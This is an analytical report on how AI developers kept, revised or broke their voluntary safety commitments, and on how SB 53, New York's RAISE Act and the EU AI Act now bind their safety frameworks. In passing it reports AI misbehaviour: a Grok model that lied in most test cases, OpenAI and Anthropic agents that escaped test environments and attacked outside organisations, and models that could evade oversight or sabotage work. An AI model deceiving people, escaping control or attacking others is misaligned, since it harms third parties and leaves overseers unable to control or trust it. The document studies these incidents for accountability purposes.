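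The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the companies more strictly, reporting on 19 February 2025 that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly met every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework on time. The two findings are consistent because METR's list recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project checked whether it contained everything the company had promised.

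Some companies' frameworks left out all or part of the red line itself. The natural reading of the pledge is that companies would stop both development and deployment if they couldn't contain a risk. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, only six had conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere had neither.

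The conditions about competitors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are also a problem because the Seoul promise makes no exception for what rivals do. The companies could reply that they set their own thresholds, and that adding slightly to a risk the world already faces from someone else is not intolerable. This is consistent with the promise's wording, but if every signatory argued this way, none would have to stop.

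Four original signatories published no framework, so their commitment to publish one counts as "breached". Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026. Inflection has a partial excuse, because most of its staff had left for Microsoft before it signed. The promise not to build or release an intolerably dangerous model is mostly untested, and no signatory appears to have abandoned a model because of it.

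### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that this broke Google's promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models. The promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google described it as its most capable model yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

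Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and a fuller one at the end of the month.

On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its international commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. The signatories included a former defence secretary, Des Browne, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. According to TIME, they wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also described the letter as a complaint about the Seoul promises. In Seoul, Google had agreed to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and on whether outside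 bodies such as government institutes had helped to test them.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Those checks are relevant to whether the model was safe, but the legislators' main complaint was that the public had no details when Google released it.

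Google's "experimental" label is a poor defence, because the White House text covers significant "public releases" and anyone could use the model. A better defence is that the text gives no deadline for the report. Google did publish a report, so it is hard to show that it broke the wording, but the same reading would excuse a report published a year late. Some delay may be justified, since a strict launch-day deadline might push testers to hurry. But a company that has finished its tests before launch should be able to publish at least a summary on launch day, and if it can't, outsiders will reasonably wonder whether it finished them.

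### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute grades developers about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six categories, from risk testing to whistleblower protection. They used mainly public documents, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the categories they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the results.

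| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

(One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just below the 2.3 needed for that.)

These grades are much harsher than the percentages in the White House study, where OpenAI could earn 83% by documenting that it had done what it promised. The index's reviewers judged whether companies' precautions were good enough for the danger, and found that even the leading companies' were not.

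The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a red line. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The finding is well supported for Anthropic and OpenAI, since anyone can compare their old and new policies. The index gives less detail about Google DeepMind and Meta.

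The main objection is that an advocacy group chose the criteria and the judges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Two of the indicators support this objection. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a careful company could disagree with that ban.

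These two indicators can't have changed the grades much, though, because they are among ten in one of the six categories. With equal weights, they would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade, or at most 0.14 points. That is enough to move OpenAI up to a C+, but it would barely alter the ranking. The reviewers' general outlook probably matters more, and outsiders can't measure its effect because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. This objection applies less to the finding about weaker pledges than to the grades, because that finding depends on the companies' own texts.

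Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places in both the index and the White House study, although the two used different methods. This is some evidence that the institute's politics did not determine the ranking. But both relied heavily on what companies publish, so they may favour companies that write a lot about safety.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. Mistral has a point about controls on use, but that doesn't explain why it has no safety framework. It promised one in Seoul, and Meta published one while still releasing its best models with open weights.

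## What separates the commitments that held from those that did not

The table groups 25 promises by outcome, using the most important one where a promise had several. It leaves out the White House commitments because the sixteen companies' records differ too much for a single verdict, and the limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contract because outsiders can't check them.

| Promise | Date | Form | Trigger | Cost of keeping it | Who could amend it | Who checked | Outcome | Reason given |
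|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | By 2025 | Usage policy, contract | Pentagon demand | Very high | Anthropic | Pentagon, courts, press | Kept under test | Unreliable models, gaps in the law |
| Anthropic: level 3 safeguards | 2023 | Safety framework | Possible help with biological weapons | 5 to 10% of staff | Board, after consulting trust | Anthropic, outside testers | Kept under test | Precaution |
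| Anthropic: no general sale of Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Announcement | Model ready | Lost sales | Anthropic | Anyone | Kept under test | Hacking risk |
| OpenAI: hold back dangerous models | Dec 2023 | Safety framework | High or Critical rating | Delayed launch | OpenAI | OpenAI, outside testers | Kept under test | Hacking risk |
| OpenAI: publish an open-weight model | Mar 2025 | Announcement | "Coming months" | Modest | OpenAI | Anyone | Kept under test | None needed |
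| Meta: open Muse Spark | Aug 2026 | Announcement | "Next few weeks" | Modest | Meta | Anyone | Kept under test | Competition with China |
| OpenAI: halt GPT-2's release if misuse appears | Aug 2019 | Announcement | Misuse or bad findings | Low | OpenAI | OpenAI, partners | Untested | None needed |
| OpenAI: assist a careful rival close to AGI | 2018 | Charter | Rival likely to succeed | Enormous | OpenAI | OpenAI | Untested | None needed |
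| DeepSeek: stay open | 2024 | Interview | Closing would pay | Low so far | DeepSeek | Anyone | Untested | Technical community |
| Seoul signatories: build no intolerably dangerous model | May 2024 | Joint pledge | Company's own threshold | Very high | Each company sets its threshold | Each company | Untested | None needed |
| Amazon: no police use of face recognition | June 2020 | Announcement, service terms | Police want to compare faces | Probably low | Amazon | Reporters, shareholders | Revised | Denies loosening it |
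| OpenAI: no military use | Before 2024 | Usage policy | Military customer | Lost contracts | OpenAI | Reporters | Revised | Clarity, security work |
| Meta: no military use of Llama | By 2024 | Usage policy | Military user | Government goodwill | Meta | Hardly anyone | Revised | American leadership |
| OpenAI: nonprofit control | 2019 | Corporate structure | Investors want ordinary shares | Harder fundraising | Board, under state supervision | Attorneys general | Revised | Need for capital |
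| Meta: open weights as the way forward | July 2024 | Essay | New leading model | Low, then high | Meta | Anyone | Revised | Safety, helping rivals |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing for superintelligence safety | July 2023 | Announcement | Four years to July 2027 | Scarce chips | OpenAI | Nobody outside | Revised | Always meant all safety work |
| Google: no weapons or norm-breaking surveillance | June 2018 | Principles page | Such a project | Lost contracts | Google | Staff, reporters | Dropped | Democracies should lead |
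| OpenAI: cap on investors' profits | 2019 | Investor agreements | Returns above the cap | Harder fundraising | OpenAI, investors | Hardly anyone | Dropped | AGI has many competitors |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag | Sept 2023 | Safety framework | Threshold passed without safeguards | Very high | Board, after consulting trust | Anthropic | Dropped | Rivals would carry on |
| OpenAI: limits on persuasive models | Dec 2023 | Safety framework | High or Critical rating | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI | Dropped | Outside its definition of severe harm |
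| xAI: open each Grok once the next is out | Feb 2025 | Musk's remark | Next launch | Modest | Musk | Anyone | Breached | None known |
| xAI: release no model that lies in over half of test cases | Aug 2025 | Safety framework | Test score | Delayed launch | xAI | Anyone | Breached | Model was for coding |
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework | May 2024 | Joint pledge | Feb 2025 deadline | Low | No procedure | METR, watchdogs | Breached by four | None common to all |
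| OpenAI: guard against misalignment in High models | Apr 2025 | Safety framework | High rating, Feb 2026 | Delayed launch | OpenAI | Watchdogs | Disputed | Ambiguous wording |
| Google: retest after large gains | By 2026 | Safety framework | Large gain, Feb 2026 | Delayed launch | Google | Watchdogs | Disputed | Earlier tests applied |

Three of these cases come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group The Midas Project. In the clearest case, xAI published its limit on lying and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test chosen for that limit. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

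The other two are harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking, without the protections against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI said those protections applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Google's updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first pointed to its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had done more testing.

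Of the 25 promises examined, companies kept six, revised six, dropped four and breached three. Four are untested and two are disputed. Broken promises attract more reporting, and the totals depend on how one divides the promises, so these figures are not a failure rate. OpenAI accounts for ten of the 25, and its safety framework accounts for three of those ten. The Seoul promise to publish a framework counts as a breach, although twelve of the sixteen original signatories published something.

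For a less selective count, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive safety frameworks from seven developers in *Silent Revision*, tracing each commitment from the older text to the newer. The older texts contained 536 commitments, counting a commitment again each time its framework changed. About 43% did not change materially, another 43% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and 14% became stronger. These figures don't show whether developers did what the texts said. Zhu used language models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and there was no second human coder.

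### Five explanations

Cost explains Meta's retreat from open weights, which became expensive once it began selling access to its models. But cost is a poor explanation for Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use, which held even though they were more expensive than any other promise that a company in the table kept.

Competition could explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. Two writers she cites, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate limits on their returns. Competition explains the end of OpenAI's military ban less well, since OpenAI deleted it more than a year before Google dropped its own. Competition can also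 push a company to keep a promise, as it did when Meta faced Chinese open models.

Government pressure helps explain why OpenAI's nonprofit kept control, since two attorneys general insisted on it. It doesn't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, because the government punished the company for refusing. One court held that the punishment was unlawful retaliation, and another upheld it under a different law. Google deleted its weapons rule eleven months before the Pentagon began requiring "any lawful use" clauses.

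Vague wording made OpenAI's promise of computing power easy to reinterpret, but xAI's limit on lying lasted only a week even though it was a specific number. Anthropic refused to support "mass surveillance", a much less precise term than xAI's numerical limit.

A sincere change of mind is the hardest explanation to test, because a company can sincerely come to believe what suits it. Anthropic's new policy is the best candidate for this explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year, and he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. Google's deletion is a poor candidate, because a company that had changed its mind about surveillance would normally explain why, and Google did not mention the old rule.

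Visibility is a better explanation than any of the five. All six promises that companies kept under test concerned something outsiders could at least partly observe, such as a launch, a download or a refusal to sign. Companies had made three of the six less than five months before the test. Two of the older three had been revised: Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard eight days before it had to meet it, and OpenAI rewrote its release rule sixteen months before Astra. The Pentagon limits were the only promise that was old, expensive and unchanged when tested.

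But xAI broke both its promises publicly. Public visibility helps a commitment hold only if someone will penalize the company for breaking it, and xAI probably had less of a reputation for caution to lose.

### Why promises weaken when they come due

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can now believe him because the bet has changed his incentives.

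Most of the promises in the table are like the buyer's bare statement. OpenAI's agreement with California is closer to the bet, because the state can go to court to enforce it. Schelling points out that a corporation's "right to be sued" lets it make promises that others will rely on. A company that can't be sued over a promise can still stake its reputation on it, but this works only if the public can see both the promise and whether it was kept. OpenAI's promise of computing power did not meet that condition.

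Schelling also warns against a threat that takes effect at some critical degree "that will be deemed intolerable", because both sides will then prefer to find that the limit hasn't quite been reached. The Seoul signatories used almost the same phrase for their thresholds. Karnofsky describes this difficulty at Anthropic, where he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he thinks the company made no unreasonable calls. Schelling suggests dividing one large consequence into many small ones, which are easier to carry out.

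*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a plan that is best when it is made can stop being best later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the better choice, and because people foresee this, they build despite the announcement.

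In the two-period version of their model, the public makes a decision x₁ that depends partly on the policy π₂ it expects later. The best plan accounts for how π₂ affects x₁. By period two, x₁ is already fixed, so a policymaker who chooses afresh ignores that effect and picks a different π₂. The two choices generally agree only if expectations of π₂ don't influence x₁, or if their influence doesn't matter to the outcome.

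Anthropic's promise to pause follows this pattern. In 2023 it could attract staff and supporters who expected the company to stop if necessary. By 2026 they had already joined or given their support, while the disadvantages of stopping still lay ahead. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, Karnofsky granted that some people had probably relied on the promise in this way, but said he had seen few specifics.

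His own defence is that Anthropic predicted the future badly. A binding rule solves Kydland and Prescott's problem, but it makes bad predictions more harmful, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI.

### The chemical industry's experiment

The American chemical industry tried joint promises without penalties in 1989. Its trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes, after the Bhopal disaster and a long decline in public trust. Members had to adopt the codes but set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

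King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of an industry self-regulation programme cut their toxic emissions faster than similar firms outside it. They used federal emissions records for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

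Firms with higher emissions for their size and sector were more likely to be members, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference in pace disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were more confident that membership hadn't made firms better than that it had made them worse. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have cited a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

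The nuclear power industry's programme was more successful than Responsible Care, which King and Lenox attribute partly to the federal regulator backing it. The industry's institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Responsible Care later added outside inspections and a system for disciplining members. King reported in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that these changes seemed to have helped, though he was partly describing the influence of his own research.

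The Seoul commitments resemble Responsible Care in its early years. Companies set their own thresholds, and nobody can expel a signatory. AI researchers also have less data than King and Lenox, who had government emissions data from before and after Responsible Care began. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they had done to fulfil it, partly so that outsiders could tell whether the commitment had changed anything.

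### When keeping a limit pays

A purely self-interested company keeps a limit when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from crossing it. This condition, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, connects the points above. The penalty includes lost customers and staff as well as fines. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Possible breach | Gain | Chance of detection | Fine | Lost business | Expected penalty | What the company does |
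|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not publishing a required report | 0.3 | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 | Publishes it |
| Skipping safety tests to launch early | 200 | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 | Skips them |
| The same, if customers would leave | 200 | 50% | 2 | 1,000 | 501 | Does the tests |
| The same, if detection is unlikely | 200 | 10% | 2 | 1,000 | About 100 | Skips them |

A $2 million fine is enough to make a company publish a report, because writing one costs little. It has almost no effect on the launch decision, where nearly all of the expected penalty comes from publicity. In the last row, a fine ten times as large would raise the expected penalty only to about 102. Doubling the chance of detection to 20% would raise it to just over 200, barely enough to change the decision. A small fine can still matter for a launch if the investigation behind it uncovers the breach or convinces customers that it happened.

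If a company can rewrite a limit before crossing it, nobody can accuse it of a breach, and it faces criticism only for the change. Under this condition, amendments should therefore be more common than breaches. In the table, companies revised or dropped ten promises and breached three.

People also have to notice a change before they can criticize it. Zhu found that readers could not fully identify 64% of material changes from the company's own account of the revision. For about half of those, the account described only the general kind of commitment that had changed. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

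### What the condition leaves out

If only money mattered, Anthropic should probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, since by its own estimate refusing put billions of dollars at risk. The condition still fits if we assume that giving way would have done the company more harm by driving off staff and customers, but with assumptions like that it would fit any decision. It is simpler to accept that some founders have convictions and will give up money for them. That gives little assurance to anyone relying on a promise, because founders can change their minds or leave.

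Employees can raise the chance that a breach is detected, because they see things outsiders can't, and they can raise the penalty for it by resigning. Google's staff helped end the company's work on Maven in this way. But employees use this power to protect what they care about, which may not be the company's commitments. In 2023 most of OpenAI's staff used it against the nonprofit board that was supposed to control the company.

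A promise can also change how a company works without any punishment by outsiders. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with getting its filters for biological weapons built. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities. Because everyone knew that the leadership had publicly committed to the goal, anyone whose decision endangered it could expect friction and possible escalation.

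He thinks this works only when a goal is ambitious but achievable. The level 4 standards seemed so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. This is a good argument for setting nearer goals, but a weaker one for removing the pause, since some dangers may require safeguards that a company can't yet build.

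### Learning or erosion?

Companies usually describe a revision as learning from experience, while critics say the company weakened its commitment under pressure. The companies' explanation is most convincing when they can name what they learned. OpenAI found that switching a model's safeguards off and on was a poor test of whether they worked. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of model weights drew effort away from duller security work that would have protected against more threats. Neither problem would have been obvious to someone drafting a policy in 2023.

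He also asks people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. That is a fair way to treat a company's policy, but it is less fair to people who relied on the policy as a promise. Several critics in the LessWrong discussion make roughly this point. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the commitment to pause.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments in Zhu's count, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This suggests erosion but doesn't prove it, because companies may have learned that their first drafts were too strict. Companies also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta. If every addition counts as a tightening, there was slightly more tightening than loosening.

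Companies' announcements of their changes are more telling, because they disclose weakenings less fully than strengthenings. Readers could not fully identify 70% of weakenings from the company's account, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" and the baseline years 2020 to 2024 from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up comparison of old and new versions, but not for version 3.0, which weakened 56 commitments and strengthened four. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and the people who write these accounts may be more excited about what they have added. Still, a company that loosened a rule because it had learned something should want to say so.

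*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar problem at xAI, which dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards without a clear justification. It recommended change logs that give reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a change reflects something the company learned or a weaker commitment. Giving reasons won't be enough on its own, because a company can find a reasonable-sounding one for almost any change.

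A better test is whether a company ever tightens a limit when doing so goes against its own interests. A company that changes its rules because it has learned more should sometimes find that a rule was too lax, even at inconvenient moments. If its commitments were eroding, it would tighten rules mainly where that took little sacrifice. Zhu's count can't be used for this test because it doesn't measure what companies gave up. The best example so far is OpenAI's 2025 decision to make its Critical level for hacking easier to reach. Astra reached that level the following year, and OpenAI held it back. But OpenAI made the change long before it had such a model, and nobody outside the company knows whether Astra would also have met the old definition.

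Williams and Freund report that, under a milder provision in Anthropic's new policy, the company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at comparable cost. The provision is useful, but it excludes cases where matching the safeguards would be more expensive, so it wouldn't help to show whether a company revised a commitment because it had learned something or simply let the commitment erode.

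Timing also helps distinguish learning from erosion. Changes prompted by newly discovered flaws should come at all stages of a policy, while erosion should cluster just before a limit starts to bind. Anthropic does poorly on this test. It narrowed its level 3 security standard at the last moment, and it removed the threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having crossed it. Karnofsky's long campaign for the rewrite is evidence for learning, since he wanted the change earlier. The record supports learning as an explanation for many of the technical revisions, but erosion better explains why the most burdensome limits so often changed shortly before they would have applied.

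Anthropic said it dropped the pause commitment because stopping alone was unwise while rivals carried on. That reason would no longer apply if the leading companies agreed to slow down and could verify that the others had done so. A company that had changed its policy only because of what it learned from experience should then be willing to bind itself again, so Anthropic's response would be a direct check on its stated reason.

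## What the record predicts for the frameworks now in force

Safety frameworks became partly a matter of law in January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. In August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies still write their own frameworks under all three laws, so their habit of amending a limit shortly before it applies is now a problem for regulators too.

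### What each law requires

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, as Nolan explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The company must then follow the framework and may not mislead anyone about whether it does.

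The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term.

Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue, according to the National Law Review. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* lists a company's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations.

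New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version, which is much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, in Davis Polk's summary, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same cap of $1 million per violation. The biggest difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could close some gaps without waiting for the legislature.

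The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their own policies. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that accept the safety chapter must write a framework and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

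Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a yearly turnover of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million. A fine that large could change a decision about launching a model, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation almost certainly wouldn't.

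### How a company can obey SB 53 and still drop a limit

Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that passes a certain hacking threshold until the company has a particular safeguard in place.

1. In March, tests show that its next model will pass the threshold. The safeguard isn't ready.
2. On 1 April, the company replaces the rule with a promise to weigh the risks and benefits of each release.
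3. On 2 April, it releases the model without the safeguard. This complies with the framework, which no longer contains the rule.
4. By 1 May, it publishes the new framework and a justification, such as that competitors already sell similar models.

The company has dropped the limit just when it would have mattered, and the public may learn why only after the launch. A prosecutor could argue that the old text binds the company until it publishes the new one, so the company would at least have to publish the change before releasing the model. No court has ruled on this. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires little of companies. As he described it, a company adopts a plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

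SB 53 still improves on purely voluntary promises. It requires a company that rewrites an important limit to tell the public and give a reason. xAI published no account of any of the four framework revisions in Zhu's study, and a company that did the same with a material change now would risk a penalty. Critics can also check a published reason later.

A company that crosses a limit in its framework and amends the framework a week later is still liable for violating the law during that week. To avoid this, it has to notice that a model is approaching a limit before the model crosses it, which is hard when test results are unclear.

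Developers must also describe how they update their frameworks, so a company that skips its own update procedure has arguably broken its framework. Anthropic's same-day replacement of its policy in February 2026 could have been a violation if a binding framework had required advance notice of changes.

EU law is harder for a company to escape by rewriting its own commitments. If a company deletes its promise to hold back a dangerous model, the European Commission can still ask whether the company reduced the risk.

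### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that sabotage work or escape control. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy. When the company withdrew the promise in February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks, but it is doubtful that the law's rule on modifications applied. Whether it did made little practical difference, because Anthropic published its reasons the same day.

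Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires lets a company set ambitious goals that it might miss. If its lawyers treated every sentence as a legal duty, it would promise less. But the most demanding promises may then fall outside SB 53. OpenAI's pairing of its *Frontier Governance Framework* with the older Preparedness Framework creates a similar uncertainty. Regulators could insist that any document a company presents as its safety policy counts as its framework, but none has publicly done so.

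### Enforcement up to December 2026

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped required protections against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance". It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the protections applied only to models able to work alone for long periods.

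OpenAI relied on indirect tests and expert judgement to conclude that the model couldn't do this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also says the model can "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That isn't conclusive, because a model can work for a long time while a person steers it.

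The timing is harder to defend than the interpretation. A company that settles an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day comes close to making a last-minute amendment, without the justification that SB 53 requires for amendments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the text ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there was no public case over the release by early December.

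California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The cover of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

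OpenAI's spokesperson said California's suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. But the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

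The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation per defendant, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more.

This approach could apply to promises that SB 53 doesn't cover, including those in blog posts and voluntary policies. Rewriting a framework doesn't change what a company has already told its customers.

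A group of states warned OpenAI on 4 August that it "may have violated State and federal law" (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). By October the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up an investigation of several developers, even as companies began adopting a self-regulatory framework from President Trump (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

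The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the EU's AI rules. Both companies had disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other organisations (three in Anthropic's case). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

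The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies win this argument, Europe's much larger fines won't cover attacks during testing. SB 53 is better designed here because it requires frameworks to address risks from a company's internal use of its models, including models that evade oversight.

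### The frameworks of five developers

The table compares the companies' main safety frameworks. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta describe the versions in METR's December 2025 comparison, with one later change at Meta.

| Developer | Firm stop condition | Competitor clause | Outside review | Who may amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly; it must keep level 3 protections, but its duty to delay depends on competitors | Built into the duty to delay | Required if it redacts important parts of a report on a highly capable model; its trust can request more | Board, after consulting the trust |
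| OpenAI | Yes, for release at High and development at Critical | Yes, with public notice | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Management, with board oversight |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, for development and deployment | Yes; its adoption of safeguards may depend on other developers | At Google's discretion | Google |
| Meta | Yes, for development and deployment | Indirect; thresholds cover only harms that its model uniquely makes possible | At Meta's discretion | Meta; since August 2026 the board approves release criteria |
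| xAI | For deployment only, in loose wording | None known | Dropped a commitment to outside testing of safeguards | xAI |

A "yes" in the stop column deserves some suspicion. Even OpenAI, whose stop conditions are the firmest in the table, decides for itself whether a model has met them and whether its safeguards are good enough.

No outsider can block an amendment at any of the five companies. Anthropic's trust comes closest to an independent check, but the company's board only has to consult it. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's safety committee could still halt a release after management had weakened the framework's text. Meta's board is less independent because Mark Zuckerberg controls the company.

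### Predictions to the end of 2027

The record suggests that companies will loosen limits that would stop them from building or releasing a model, and keep or tighten rules on reporting and testing, which are less of a burden. The percentages below are rough judgements.

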